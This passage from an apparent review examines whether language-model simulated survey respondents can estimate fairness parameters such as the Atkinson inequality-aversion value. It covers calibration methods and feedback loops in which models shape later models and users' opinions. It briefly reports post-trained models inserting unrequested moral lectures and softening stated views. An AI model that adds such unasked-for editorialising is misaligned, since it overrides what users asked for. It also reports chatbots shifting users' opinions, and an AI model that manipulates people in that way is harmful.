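The regression also provides a benchmark for the models. It is fitted to other participants' answers and uses the same 31 attributes to predict what a person will say. Across the 15 questions, its predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with people's answers, compared with 0.28 for Gemini's answers and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini's. On redistribution, the regression's correlation was only 0.31, so it is a low benchmark there.

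Suchecki and Florès cite a 2026 study that used an even simpler baseline. In it, Kumagae and Kaneko compared six language models with a program that uses no information about individual respondents. The program draws each answer independently, in proportion to how often people gave it. On two American surveys, its sets of answers covered the range of real people's answers better than the models' did.

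These contests aren't entirely fair to the models. The regression has already seen thousands of human answers to the question it predicts, and the random program knows the totals. Neither can answer a question that nobody has asked before, which is the main reason for wanting a simulation. But the regression does show that the persona contained useful information about people's views that the models failed to use. (Whether human answers can also correct a model is a separate matter.)

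Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, made a similar comparison on questions about economic inequality. They used 63 questions and the responses of 1,000 Americans from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey. They gave each model eight of a person's other answers, with or without a demographic record of 15 items such as income, race and religion. The main comparison used eleven open models, from Llama 3.1 (2024) to newer ones such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. They also tested three closed models: GPT-4.1, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5.

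For the open models, the researchers recorded the probability of every option rather than collecting one answer per prompt. This gives a model credit for assigning a fairly high probability to a minority answer, even if it would always give the majority one.

The open models still did badly on the overall distribution of opinion. In this survey and a second one on national identity, 22 to 51 percent of the simulated answers produced without the demographic record would have had to change to match people's totals. A regression given the same information was off by about 2 percent. Adding the record brought the median model less than one percentage point closer.

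The record helped more with differences between groups. Wang, Shan and Ku listed 1,281 cases in the Pew survey where two groups reliably differed by at least 5 percentage points. The median open model reproduced 42 percent of these differences with the record, up from 23 percent without it. The best models of either kind reached about 60 percent, and the regression reached 82 percent.

The models were much better at predicting people's circumstances, such as their savings and debts, than their attitudes to government and inequality.

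| Group differences reproduced | Median open model | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | 76% | 92% |
| Attitudes | 22% | 77% |
| Circumstances, differences of 20 points or more | 92% | 99% |
| Attitudes, differences of 20 points or more | 34% | 94% |

The researchers split the questions this way after the fact, so the comparison is exploratory, but the gap is very large. It matters for distributive parameters because they depend on attitudes. A model may correctly predict that a poor family has no savings but predict poorly what the family thinks the government should do about it.

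White respondents were 20 points more likely than Black respondents to say that reducing economic inequality should not be a federal priority, but seven of the eleven open models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing an adequate income in retirement, and seven models got the direction of this difference wrong. The models reproduced differences by income better than differences by religion. The typical simulated difference between income groups was 71 percent of its real size, though this figure covers questions about circumstances as well as attitudes.

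Even when a model reproduces group differences correctly, its answers may reveal little about the people in those groups. Wang, Shan and Ku tested this by giving each model one person's eight answers together with another person's demographic record. People with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely than those with incomes of $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks or similar investments outside a retirement account. In the median model's answers, the difference was 51 points when grouped by the income in the prompt, but 2 points when grouped by the actual income of the person who had given the eight answers. The model's answers depended mostly on the stated income and little on what the person had said. This fits the earlier evidence that models misportray identity groups, but here the models also had eight real answers from each person.

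In each of the five model families that Wang, Shan and Ku tested at two sizes, the larger version reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the Pew differences. The problem may therefore shrink as models improve, but the best models here are still about 20 points short of a regression.

### Why spread matters when the average is right

This matters even to a developer who needs only one number for her system, as the Atkinson parameter, ε, shows. With the earlier incomes of 10,000 and 40,000, an extra dollar for the poorer person counts 4 to the power ε times as much as one for the richer person.

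Suppose half the public has an ε of 0 and cares only about the total, while the other half has an ε of 2. Every simulated respondent has an ε of 1. The average ε is 1 in both cases, so a check on averages would find a perfect match. But the average weight on the poorer person's dollar is

$$\frac{4^0 + 4^2}{2} = \frac{1 + 16}{2} = 8.5$$

for the public, and 4 for the simulation. The weight grows faster and faster as ε rises, so the more egalitarian half raises the average by more than the other half lowers it.

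A simulation with some spread, but less than people's, makes a smaller error of the same kind. If half its respondents have an ε of 1 + s and half have 1 − s, the average weight is

$$\frac{4^{1+s} + 4^{1-s}}{2}$$

In the table, s comes from the ratio of model to human standard deviations in the surveys above. This is only an illustration, because an answer on a survey scale isn't an Atkinson parameter.

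| Spread relative to people's | Where the ratio comes from | Average weight on the poorer person's dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | people | 8.5 |
| 0.77 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, reducing income differences | 6.5 |
| 0.69 | GPT-5-mini, reducing income differences | 6.0 |
| 0.44 | GPT-3.5, equal incomes or incentives | 4.8 |
| 0 | no disagreement | 4 |

The developer could avoid the discrepancy by averaging the values of ε before calculating the weight, which gives 4 for both groups. Or she could average the inverse weights, which measure how much the richer person's dollar counts relative to the poorer person's. The public's answers are then 1 and 1/16, which average about 0.53, so the poorer person's dollar counts about 1.9 times as much as the richer person's. The three methods give weights of 8.5, 4 and 1.9 from the same people's views. Each method treats everyone's opinion equally in some sense,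 and choosing between them is an ethical decision.

The simulated answers are identical, so a researcher gets an average of 4 whichever method she uses, and would never discover that she had a choice of methods.

Voting gives different results too. Suppose a programme takes a dollar from the richer person and delivers 50 cents to the poorer one. The half of the public with an ε of 2 would approve, since they require only about 6 cents to arrive, and the half with an ε of 0 would object, since they require the whole dollar. Every simulated respondent has an ε of 1, which requires 25 cents, so all of them would approve. If only 10 cents arrived, half the public would still approve, but every simulated respondent would object. A school board could not tell from either unanimous result that its parents were evenly divided.

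### Countries and groups

Zhou and colleagues used only the American part of the World Values Survey, and the Pew survey is also American. The study using the European Social Survey adds 28 countries, but its main results on redistribution combine them, so they don't show whether the models' shift was larger in, say, Poland than in Austria. Its prompts were all in English and gave the country as one line of the persona.

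Country labels do carry some information. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) used the same round of the survey and found that adding the label raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. The label hardly helped to predict individuals' answers. On redistribution, country was the most important attribute for real respondents but wasn't among the top three for either Gemini or GPT-5-mini. A developer who wanted a separate distributive parameter for each country would be relying on one of the weakest parts of the simulation.

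None of these studies tested redistribution attitudes in Africa, Latin America or South and East Asia. Suchecki and Florès cite a 2026 comparison by Chen and colleagues that covered 67,201 people in 74 countries, but it was about economic preferences more generally. The models matched individuals only modestly, and they recovered most of the demographic patterns but only about half of the cultural ones.

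The Pew comparison covers US groups defined by income, race, religion, age and several other characteristics. The main results treat each characteristic separately, so it is much harder to tell how well models do on combinations, such as poor Catholics or wealthy atheists.

None of these studies gave the same simulated respondents both an attitude item and a spectator decision, although Harrs and Sterba did this with people.

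## Can human data correct the simulated answers?

In the European and Pew comparisons, the regression had an advantage over the language models because it was fitted to many people's answers to the question it was predicting. Researchers could give the models some of those answers too, as a middle position between replacing people and relying on them alone. On this view, researchers should use simulated respondents only after fitting them to human data, or only to make a human survey more precise. Either way, they need a human anchor, which is a set of fresh answers from real people used to estimate or correct a parameter. How much they save depends on how large the anchor has to be.

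### Personas with adjustable traits

Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, tried to correct a model through its prompts. They started with the six two-option Charness-Rabin games that Horton had given to GPT-3. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, played each game 1,000 times without instructions. The share of its choices going to a given option differed from the human share by an average of 42 percentage points.

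They then wrote a persona prompt with three scores from 1 to 10 for how much the agent cares about the combined payoff (efficiency), its own payoff (self-interest) and fairness between the players (inequity aversion). Three agents with different scores represented the population, with equal weight. A search program tried 20 sets of scores and kept the one that brought the agents' choices closest to people's across all six games. With that set, the average error fell to 20 points.

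| Agent | Efficiency | Self-interest | Inequity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 2 |

The third agent is recognisably selfish, but the first agent's instructions give top priority to both its own payoff and fairness, which is hard to make sense of as a moral view. The search tried only 20 sets, so others might fit equally well. The scores are settings that make GPT-4o's choices look more like people's, so a developer can't read an envy or Atkinson parameter off them. To estimate either, she would have to give the tuned agents more choices and fit the formula to those.

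Manning and Horton next tested the same three agents on games they hadn't used for tuning. Twenty were two-stage games from the same 2002 study, in which the first player either took a fixed split or let the second player choose between two others. Eight were new games with three players. In one, the chooser could take $1.00 and leave the others $0.75 each, or take $0.50 and leave them $1.00 each. The researchers registered the design and the agents' scores before collecting choices from 494 people.

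| Average error in percentage points | No instructions | Tuned agents |
|---|---|---|
| Six games used for tuning | 42 | 20 |
| Two-stage games, first player | 52 | 17 |
| Two-stage games, second player | 29 | 15 |
| New three-player games | 25.9 | 20.6 |

Always predicting an even split does fairly well by this measure, though it uses no information about people. Based on the published human results, it would have missed by about 21 points for first players and 27 for second players. GPT-4o without instructions did worse than this baseline, while the tuned agents did better.

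It isn't clear that the tuned agents predicted the new games better than a constant 50-50 guess would have. People agreed unanimously in one of those games and, as Manning and Horton describe it, split fairly evenly in the rest. If those splits were on average closer than about 66 to 34, the constant guess would have been more accurate.

### Why a fairness score might carry over

Suppose people in a 20-dollar dictator game give away between 6 and 9 dollars. A researcher could reproduce this by telling a model to pick a random number between 6 and 9, or by telling it that it is self-interested but fair. Setting aside half of the human answers as a test wouldn't help her choose, because both prompts would pass. Trying both prompts on a 5-dollar game would help, because the first would have the dictator give away more money than the game provides. The second prompt still makes sense in that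 game and in one where three people pay into a common pool.

The fairness prompt describes a motive that people bring to many games, so a model may be able to apply it to payoffs it hasn't seen. The random-number prompt describes only the result of one game. Manning and Horton therefore recommend limiting the candidate prompts to motives from an established theory and testing them on a different game from the one used for tuning.

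As a control, the researchers repeated the search with three irrelevant traits: swimming ability, fondness for the sitcom *New Girl* and passion for taxidermy. No combination of scores matched people better than GPT-4o without instructions, even in the six games used for tuning. In the new three-player games, the irrelevant personas missed by 26.4 points.

This control shows that the tuning worked only with relevant traits. It doesn't show that an irrelevant persona that fitted the first games would fail in later ones, because no irrelevant persona fitted the first games. Another of their experiments, on strategic games, gives better evidence of that kind of failure. Agents told to pick particular numbers sometimes matched people in one version of a game but failed in other versions. Agents tuned on levels of strategic reasoning cut the error by 53 to 73 percent in four new games.

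In a random sample of 1,490 further strategic games, the tuned agents on average gave people's actual choices 1.54 times the probability that GPT-4o gave them without instructions, but only 1.22 times the probability given by treating every option as equally likely.

The argument also assumes that the strength of a person's motives stays about the same from one question to the next. This is doubtful for distributive questions, because estimates of the Atkinson parameter vary so much with the kind of question. An agent tuned on one kind would need to become more or less averse to inequality on another, but its scores provide no basis for that change.

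### Changing the model

Prompts may also fail because of the model's training. Lyman (2025, *Sociological Methods & Research*) compared base and post-trained versions of six open models from 2023 and 2024: two sizes each of Gemma 2 and Llama 3, plus Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. In the first test, each prompt described a person who liked, disliked or felt neutral about a group, such as atheists or Democrats, and asked for that person's opinion of the group.

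Base models gave an opinion consistent with the stated attitude nearly 80 percent of the time. Post-trained models did so nearly 20 percentage points less often, even when instructed not to editorialise. A third of the prompts specified dislike. About a third of the base models' answers contained something negative, compared with 9 percent of the post-trained models' answers. When the post-trained models received exactly the same prompt as the base models, about 40 percent of their answers included a moral lecture.

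In the second test, which had human answers for comparison, the models listed four words to describe supporters of each American party on behalf of 1,322 real survey participants. This time the post-trained models followed the instructions better than the base models, and their words, like people's, usually made the writer's own party easier to identify. But their words were more positive and less extreme than people's. People used harsher words for Republicans than for Democrats. The base models reproduced that difference, but post-training greatly reduced it.

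Lyman concludes that neither base models nor post-trained models are better in general. A researcher who switches to a base model therefore still needs human answers to tell which version is closer on her question. The choice between them could well matter in surveys on redistribution, since some respondents will say that the poor have only themselves to blame, and a post-trained model may soften that view. But Lyman didn't test this, and the two versions were almost equally consistent on prompts about political parties.

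A researcher can also train a model on people's answers. *Fair Like Us?* did this with a small set of treasure-sharing judgments, and Phi-4 then answered yes to every share in two of the treatments. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, used more data and trained the model's probabilities for all the options instead of training it to give a single answer.

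The method has two steps. The first trains the model to assign each option a probability equal to the share of a group that chose it. A group is everyone who gave the same answers to five or six background questions, so some groups are tiny and their shares are unreliable. The second step compares groups that differ in one characteristic, such as living in a city or a village, and pools the difference across all such pairs. The model then learns to apply the pooled difference to the smaller group, so its predictions for a group of twelve elderly villagers, for example, also draw on the answers of thousands of other people.

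Researchers have to compare the method's accuracy with that of the human answers used for training, because they already have those answers. On 20 questions from each of five large surveys, the human answers alone had an average distance of 0.135 from the full survey's results, where zero would be a perfect match. Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, had a distance of 0.808 before training, 0.121 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.106 after both steps. For Llama 3 8B, ordinary fine-tuning left a distance of 0.139, slightly worse than using the human answers directly.

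Huang and colleagues calculate that their method needs 53 to 69 percent less human data for the same accuracy, although the advantage becomes marginal once the human sample is large. They justify the method by assuming that the effect of each characteristic does not depend on the others. This assumption often fails for views about fairness. Harrs and Sterba found that meritocrats who blamed inequality on luck tended to support redistribution strongly. If that belief matters less to egalitarians, pooling the two groups would understate its effect on meritocrats and overstate its effect on egalitarians.

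These corrections all require some human answers to the question itself. To handle unseen questions, Huang and colleagues trained the models on one part of the World Values Survey in 46 countries and tested them on another. They also held out eight African countries. The table gives the distances for Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tried. These distances are on a different scale from the figures above.

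| Test | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, same countries | 0.088 | 0.062 | 0.051 |
| Same questions, new countries | 0.105 | 0.067 | 0.062 |
| New questions, new countries | 0.101 | 0.073 | 0.069 |

Training reduced the error even on unseen questions, but more than half of the original error remained. When the countries were also new, about two-thirds remained. In new countries, the second step added little to ordinary fine-tuning, probably because the differences between groups vary by country. The only comparisons are with other language-model methods. For the African countries, reusing the average answer from the 46 training countries might have done as well.

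Asking a model for percentages instead of individual answers can also help. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked models to predict how groups such as Democrats would answer a question. Some prompts included the group's real answers to five similar questions. When Claude 3 Opus wrote out 30 individual answers, about 33 percent of them would have had to change to match the group. When it stated the percentages directly, the figure was 23 percent. Answers spread evenly over the options would have scored 36 percent. Models of that generation could apparently describe the spread of opinion more accurately than they could reproduce it by simulating one respondent after another.

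### Subtracting the error

The statistical alternative, called prediction-powered inference, leaves the model as it is and corrects the overall estimate afterwards. The researcher puts the question to a random sample of people, has the model simulate the same people, and measures the model's average error. She then uses that error to correct the estimate from a much larger set of simulated answers. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) proposes a version for social science that treats simulated answers as potentially informative observations alongside human ones.

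Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, write the estimator as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda\,\hat y_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j - \lambda\,\hat y_j\right)$$

Here n is the number of people who answer the question themselves, and N is the number of other people whom the model simulates. A person's real answer is y, and a simulated answer is ŷ. The first term is the simulated average, and the second is the correction. The setting λ ranges from 0, where the estimate ignores the model, to 1, where it uses the model fully.

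Suppose the school district asks whether struggling pupils' points should get extra weight. It uses its records to simulate the answers of 10,000 parents, and 70 percent of those answers are yes. It also asks 500 other parents, chosen at random, and simulates their answers too. Among these 500, simulated support is 12 percentage points higher than real support. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 70 − 12, or 58 percent.

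The model contributes to this estimate only when average simulated support among the 500 differs from the simulated average for all parents. If both averages were 70 percent, real support among the 500 would be 58 percent, and the district could have used that figure without any simulation. If simulated support among the 500 was instead 73 percent and their real support was 61, the estimate is still 58. The higher simulated average suggests that the sample happens to contain unusually supportive kinds of parents, and the estimator adjusts for this.

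So the model doesn't need to know how much support there is. It needs to know which parents are more likely to say yes.

### How many interviews this saves

Krsteski and colleagues give the variance of the estimate, which determines its margin of error:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\lambda^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat y)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(y-\lambda\hat y)}{n}$$

The method beats a survey of people alone only if this is smaller than Var(y)/n. With 10,000 simulated parents, the first term is already tiny. The second depends on the 500 people and on r, the correlation between their real and simulated answers. The best choice of λ makes the 500 interviews worth as much as

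$$\frac{n}{1 - \dfrac{r^2}{1 + n/N}}$$

interviews without a model. The table works this out for the district. The margins are in percentage points, at 95 percent confidence, and 500 interviews alone would give ±4.3.

| Correlation r | Margin with λ = 1 | Margin with the best λ | What 500 interviews are worth with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±6.0 | ±4.3 | 500 |
| 0.28 | ±5.1 | ±4.2 | 540 |
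| 0.5 | ±4.3 | ±3.8 | 656 |
| 0.7 | ±3.4 | ±3.2 | 938 |

Suchecki and Florès found a correlation of 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash across their 15 European questions. A model with that correlation would save the district 40 interviews out of 540. With λ = 1, the model would make the estimate less precise than the interviews alone. Simulating a million parents instead of 10,000 would barely help, because the uncertainty comes mostly from the 500 interviews.

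Krsteski and colleagues tested the method on three American survey questions, about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court, with 100 human answers each. They used four small models from 2024: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini. The four ways of simulating respondents missed the true averages by 35 to 86 percent without correction, and correction with the best λ reduced the error to 3 to 5 percent.

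The average λ, the weight given to the simulated answers, was about 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 on the three questions, so the corrected estimates were mostly the human averages. The gain in precision was usually a few percent. In the best case, 100 interviews combined with simulated answers gave the same precision as 114 interviews alone. With λ set to 1, they gave the precision of only 57 to 68 interviews, averaged over the questions.

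These savings are far smaller than the 53 to 69 percent that Huang and colleagues report, probably because the two methods estimate different things. A few hundred people already give a decent overall average, so a model adds little. In a small group, human answers are scarce, so information from elsewhere helps more. But the estimator does come with a valid margin of error, whereas a district using a fine-tuned model couldn't tell how wrong the model was without more human answers.

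A district could use human answers both to train the model and to correct its error, but the two uses need answers from different people. With 1,000 human answers to the diet question, Krsteski and colleagues got the smallest error by using a fifth for training and the rest for correction.

The method helps most when interviews are expensive, the district has records for many more people than it can interview, and the model predicts well who is a supporter and who is an opponent. The people interviewed must also be a random sample of the population being studied. For example, correcting a model with the Cornell MBA students' answers would give a precise estimate of only MBA students' views.

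A single overall correction may not fix every group's answers. On the diet question, it reduced the error in six of seven groups but raised the error for women from 4.6 to 7.3 percent. If a model overstates support among rich parents and understates it among poor ones, subtracting the same amount from both leaves the gap between them wrong. The district would need a separate correction for each group. With only 50 poor parents in the sample, interviews alone would give a margin of error of about ±14 points for that group.

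A developer also has to correct the number she will use. In the earlier example, the public and the simulated respondents had the same average Atkinson parameter, so the estimator would show no error in it. If she first converts each answer into a weight on the poorer person's dollar, the estimator shows the difference between the public's average weight of 8.5 and the simulation's 4. She can also recover the spread of opinion in the whole population by separately correcting the share of people who choose each option.

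If nobody has put a question to people, the developer has no human answers to check the model against, and so no correction to subtract. She could borrow the 12-point correction from a similar question, but a model can overstate support on one question and understate it on another. If the model understates support by 12 points on the new question, subtracting another 12 would leave her estimate 24 points too low.

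## How AI systems could come to set their own distributive parameters

A developer with no human answers can survey the model again next year, but by then the model may have changed, partly because of the answers it gave this year. This would be a circular loop, in which a model's answers set the parameters of AI systems that then supply or shape the next answers. Suppose the school district surveys simulated parents and uses the result to set its tutoring system's Atkinson parameter, ε, which controls how much weight it gives to reducing inequality. The system allocates tutoring hours and writes explanations to families, and a company trains its next model on those explanations. That model then simulates the parents in the next survey.

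The individual steps of the loop are better documented than the loop as a whole. None of the studies described here reports a deployed system whose inequality aversion came from a model's answers, though none included a search for one. LinkedIn's formula had an explicit setting for inequality aversion, but Saint-Jacques and colleagues recommended asking a human decision-maker for its value.

### How answers can get back to a model

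A model could most directly set its own distributive parameters by answering the questions that developers use to tune it or its successor. In post-training, companies usually push a model towards answers that a judge ranks highly. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, point out that earlier models write or rank the candidate answers. When a model ranks answers to a question about who should get the last hospital bed, it is in effect answering a fairness survey. Developers' use of models for ranking is well documented, but it is conjecture that such rankings have changed how much weight a later model gives to the worse-off.

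Model-written text can also enter later training data without anyone running a survey, because language models write a growing share of online text and companies train new models on text from the web. For example, a parent might post a chatbot's explanation of why struggling pupils deserve more help, and a future model might learn from the post. Retraining studies show that models pick up traits from each other's text, but the studies below didn't measure inequality aversion.

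In the remaining route, an AI system could influence the people whose views are used to set its parameter. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) cites experiments in which writing assistants and chatbots shifted users' opinions. A company could then survey those users, or train its model on their ratings of the model's answers. Every response would come from a real person, but the model would have helped to form it. The influence on opinions is documented, but it is conjecture that it extends to views about fair shares and that those views are then used to set an AI system's parameter.

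### Models already trade equality against output

A loop needs a starting value, and models have one even if nobody set it. In the *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models, mostly from 2025, assign work to 12 smaller language models. In each run, the allocating model chose which recipient tried each of 50 questions from mathematics or question-answering tests, then saw whether the recipient succeeded and what the attempt cost.

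The researchers treated receiving a task as a benefit, like a job opportunity. They measured equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient got, and efficiency as successes relative to costs. The leaderboard score is the product of the two. They also scored some simple rules that don't use a language model.

| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
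| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version), ranked 1st | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Kimi K2, ranked 3rd | 0.637 | 47.6 | 28.5 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS, ranked 4th | 0.446 | 69.5 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, ranked 20th | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: choose among those with the best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |

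Shi and colleagues conclude that most models are strongly utilitarian, meaning they put group output ahead of equality. The models did allocate much less equally than random choice would, but a competent utilitarian should have come close to the second rule's efficiency of 122, and no model reached 70. GPT-5's allocations were less than half as equal as those of the fewest-tasks rule and only about 14 percent more efficient. Random choice outscored 15 of the 20 models.

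Shi and colleagues found that several highly rated chatbots relied on the initial ratings they were given for each recipient, even when later results didn't support those ratings, so poor judgement accounts for some of the inequality. A developer can't infer an Atkinson parameter from these scores, because a model that favours the wrong recipients looks indifferent to equality whatever its priorities.

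The balance between equality and efficiency also depended on the prompt. Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning lowered its equality score from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening ten of the models with penalties for inequality raised their equality scores by 0.08 on average and lowered their efficiency by about 6 points. The study had no human allocators, so it can't show whether people would have shared the work more equally.

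In the leaderboard score, a 10 percent rise in equality counts as much as a 10 percent rise in efficiency. This weighting is itself a distributive parameter, and a company that trained a model to score higher would be adopting it, perhaps without noticing.

### The loop in numbers

The following model is an original illustration, not a published result, and its numbers are invented. Let H be people's true parameter and L the share of survey answers that are simulated. The language model answers with the system's current parameter plus a shift b, which might come from post-training or from the wording of the survey. The developer averages all the answers and uses the result as the next parameter:

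$$\varepsilon_{\text{next}} = (1-L)H + L(\varepsilon_{\text{current}} + b)$$

The parameter stops changing when the next value equals the current one. Solving for that value gives

$$\varepsilon^* = H + \frac{Lb}{1-L}$$

Suppose people's parameter is 1, the system starts there, and the model's shift is 0.2.

| Simulated share L | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
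| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.18 | 1.74 | 2.17 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 3.00 | never |

The problem is hard to see after the first survey. If nine in ten answers are simulated, the parameter is only 0.18 too high after one round, but it eventually ends up 1.8 too high. For the earlier pair of incomes, 10,000 and 40,000, an error of 1.8 would raise the weight on the poorer person's extra dollar from 4 to about 49.

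A shift in the other direction is at least as worrying. If b is −0.2, the parameter settles at zero when five-sixths of the answers are simulated, so the system considers only the total. When nine-tenths are simulated (L = 0.9), it settles at −0.8, and a dollar for the richer person counts about three times as much as a dollar for the poorer person.

When every answer is simulated, no human data anchor the parameter, so H drops out of the formula. The parameter then drifts without limit in the direction set by b. If b is zero, it stays at its starting value, even if that value was entered by mistake.

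The model assumes that H, L and b stay the same in every round, that the developer averages human and simulated answers without telling them apart, and that nothing stops the parameter from becoming absurd, though a real developer might notice long before ε reached 20. The most important assumption is that the language model's answers follow the system's current parameter. If the language model always answered 1.2 regardless of that parameter, the parameter at L = 0.9 would go to 1.18 and stay there, as with an ordinary survey error. How serious the loop is therefore depends on whether training on a model's outputs passes on its tendencies, and whether those tendencies grow.

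### Which traits survive retraining

Models do inherit traits from other models whose answers they are trained on, but not consistently. In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) trained three open models from 2023 (Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mixtral 8x7B) on answers that Llama 2 7B or Mixtral had written to 52,000 everyday prompts. The prompts weren't designed to bring out any particular trait, but Llama 2 13B's score for bias about disability rose from 7.7 to 13.9 percent after training on Llama 2 7B's answers. In other cases, a model became less biased after training on the answers of a more biased one.

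After training on another model's text, a model also agreed more often with that model about which of two answers was better. Mixtral agreed with people about 10 percentage points less often after training on Llama 2's answers, while Llama 2 7B agreed with people about 5 points more often after training on Mixtral's. If a company uses such a model to rank training answers, the rankings may pass on the other model's preferences. None of the tests concerned sharing money, but the results suggest that a developer couldn't predict even the sign of b from knowing which model wrote the training text.

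Roe and colleagues tested whether traits grow over many rounds in which each model writes training data for the next. They gave small open models from the Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 families one of seven traits, such as superstition, flattery or contempt for humanity. A second language model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first trained model.

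When the models learned by imitating written answers or documents, traits mostly persisted or faded. Traits grew in only 12 of the 270 runs with documents, and small changes could remove this effect. One superstitious trait grew when the researchers started with 24 examples but nearly vanished when they started with 26. With larger datasets, a trait could last 20 rounds without growing.

In the illustration, a trait that persists corresponds to a b of zero. Persistence is better than drift, but it can still do harm. Phi4's choices behind the veil of ignorance implied an inequality aversion of about 4 or more, and a series of models that passed on such a value unchanged would keep it indefinitely if nobody asked people what they prefer.

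Traits did grow reliably from round to round, in some runs to an extreme, when Roe and colleagues trained on preferences. In each round, they trained the model to favor the previous version's answers over the original model's, and they continued training from the latest version. When they restarted each round from the original model, traits mostly did not grow. A company could therefore prevent much of this growth by restarting from an earlier model instead of repeatedly updating the latest one.

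The experiment assumes that users always prefer the newer model's answers, though real users would presumably object at some point. Roe and colleagues also found that amplified models tended to become incoherent, sometimes writing almost nothing but emojis, and they regard this as a natural limit on amplification. Incoherence may not limit the amplification of a distributive parameter, because a system with an ε of 2.8 can explain its decisions just as fluently as one with an ε of 1.

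Developers might also miss the change if they monitor only general ability. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) compared models trained repeatedly on synthetic text with models trained on human-written text. One measure was the gap between men and women in how accurately a model identified their occupations from biographies. The gap stayed between about 11 and 13 with human text but reached 14 to 20 with synthetic text, depending on the method. The gap generally widened before scores on a broad knowledge test had fallen much.

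### Letting people choose the training data

On the optimistic view, people can steer later models because they usually post the answers they like and delete the rest. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study this mathematically. In each round, a model produces several outputs, a person picks one, and the next model learns to imitate the picks. They prove that the outputs move towards those people like best. When people pick from many candidates, the process has the same effect as standard training on human preferences, and each round weakens the original model's influence.

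People's choices could correct a bad starting value. If people kept rejecting GPT-5's unequal allocations in favor of more equal ones, later models would allocate more equally without anyone specifying a value for ε.

But Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the variance in how much people like the outputs shrinks to zero, so the model ends up producing only the favourites. Suppose a model proposes an equal split with probability p and an efficient but unequal one otherwise. People see two proposals at a time, and when the two differ, 60 percent choose the equal one. The share of equal splits in the next model is then

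$$p_{\text{next}} = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\times 0.6$$

Starting from one half, the share is 55 percent after one round, 74 percent after five, 89 percent after ten and 99 percent after twenty. The model's answers become almost unanimous while 40 percent of the public still disagree. Curation correctly follows the majority view but nearly eliminates the minority view, the same loss of spread already seen in simulated surveys.

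Mixing in human data in each round limits this. Ferbach and colleagues show that the model then stays within a bounded distance of the human data, and that people still prefer its outputs to its initial ones. In the example, suppose the training data includes people's own proposals, 60 percent of which are equal splits. The model settles at about 65 percent equal splits if these proposals make up half of the data, and at about 84 percent if they make up a tenth.

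People who curate a model's answers also can't select one it never proposes. In Hosseini and Khanna's sixth problem, for example, a third of people chose the equal division, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet never proposed it. Curators who wanted equality could have picked only the least unequal of its answers. The curators may also not represent the people affected. Chatbot users aren't a random sample of the public, and the families who most need tutoring may never rate an answer.

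Curation can even backfire when models learn from each other. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two models that train on a mixture of real data, each other's outputs and outputs that people have selected. More human selection improves a single model's match with its users' preferences. When there are two models, selecting one model's outputs also changes the other's training data, which in turn affects the first. Under conditions the paper identifies, more selection makes a model match its own users' preferences less well in the long run.

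Suppose one company's users favour equality, another's favour total output, and each company trains on text from both models. The first company's extra efforts to please its users could change the second model in ways that undo the improvement. Zhang and colleagues prove that both models converge to a stable point if each round contains enough real data. But a stable parameter can still be inaccurate, as in the illustration above, where the parameter at L = 0.9 is stable once it reaches 2.8.

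### When people's views move too

All these results treat people's preferences as fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) instead analyses a model and users who change each other. It finds that the possible end states differ from those with fixed preferences, and offers a method for steering the outcome by choosing how much outside data to add and of what kind. The experiments used images and news text, not judgements about sharing.

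Suppose that, in the illustration, the district instead surveys only real parents and sets the system's parameter to their average. A chatbot with the same parameter then advises the parents, but its advice is 0.2 closer to equality than its parameter, and the parents move a tenth of the way towards that advice. After a few rounds, the parents' average and the system's parameter are both rising by about 0.018 per round, without limit. In each new survey, the system is only about 0.018 behind the parents, so it appears to match them almost perfectly.

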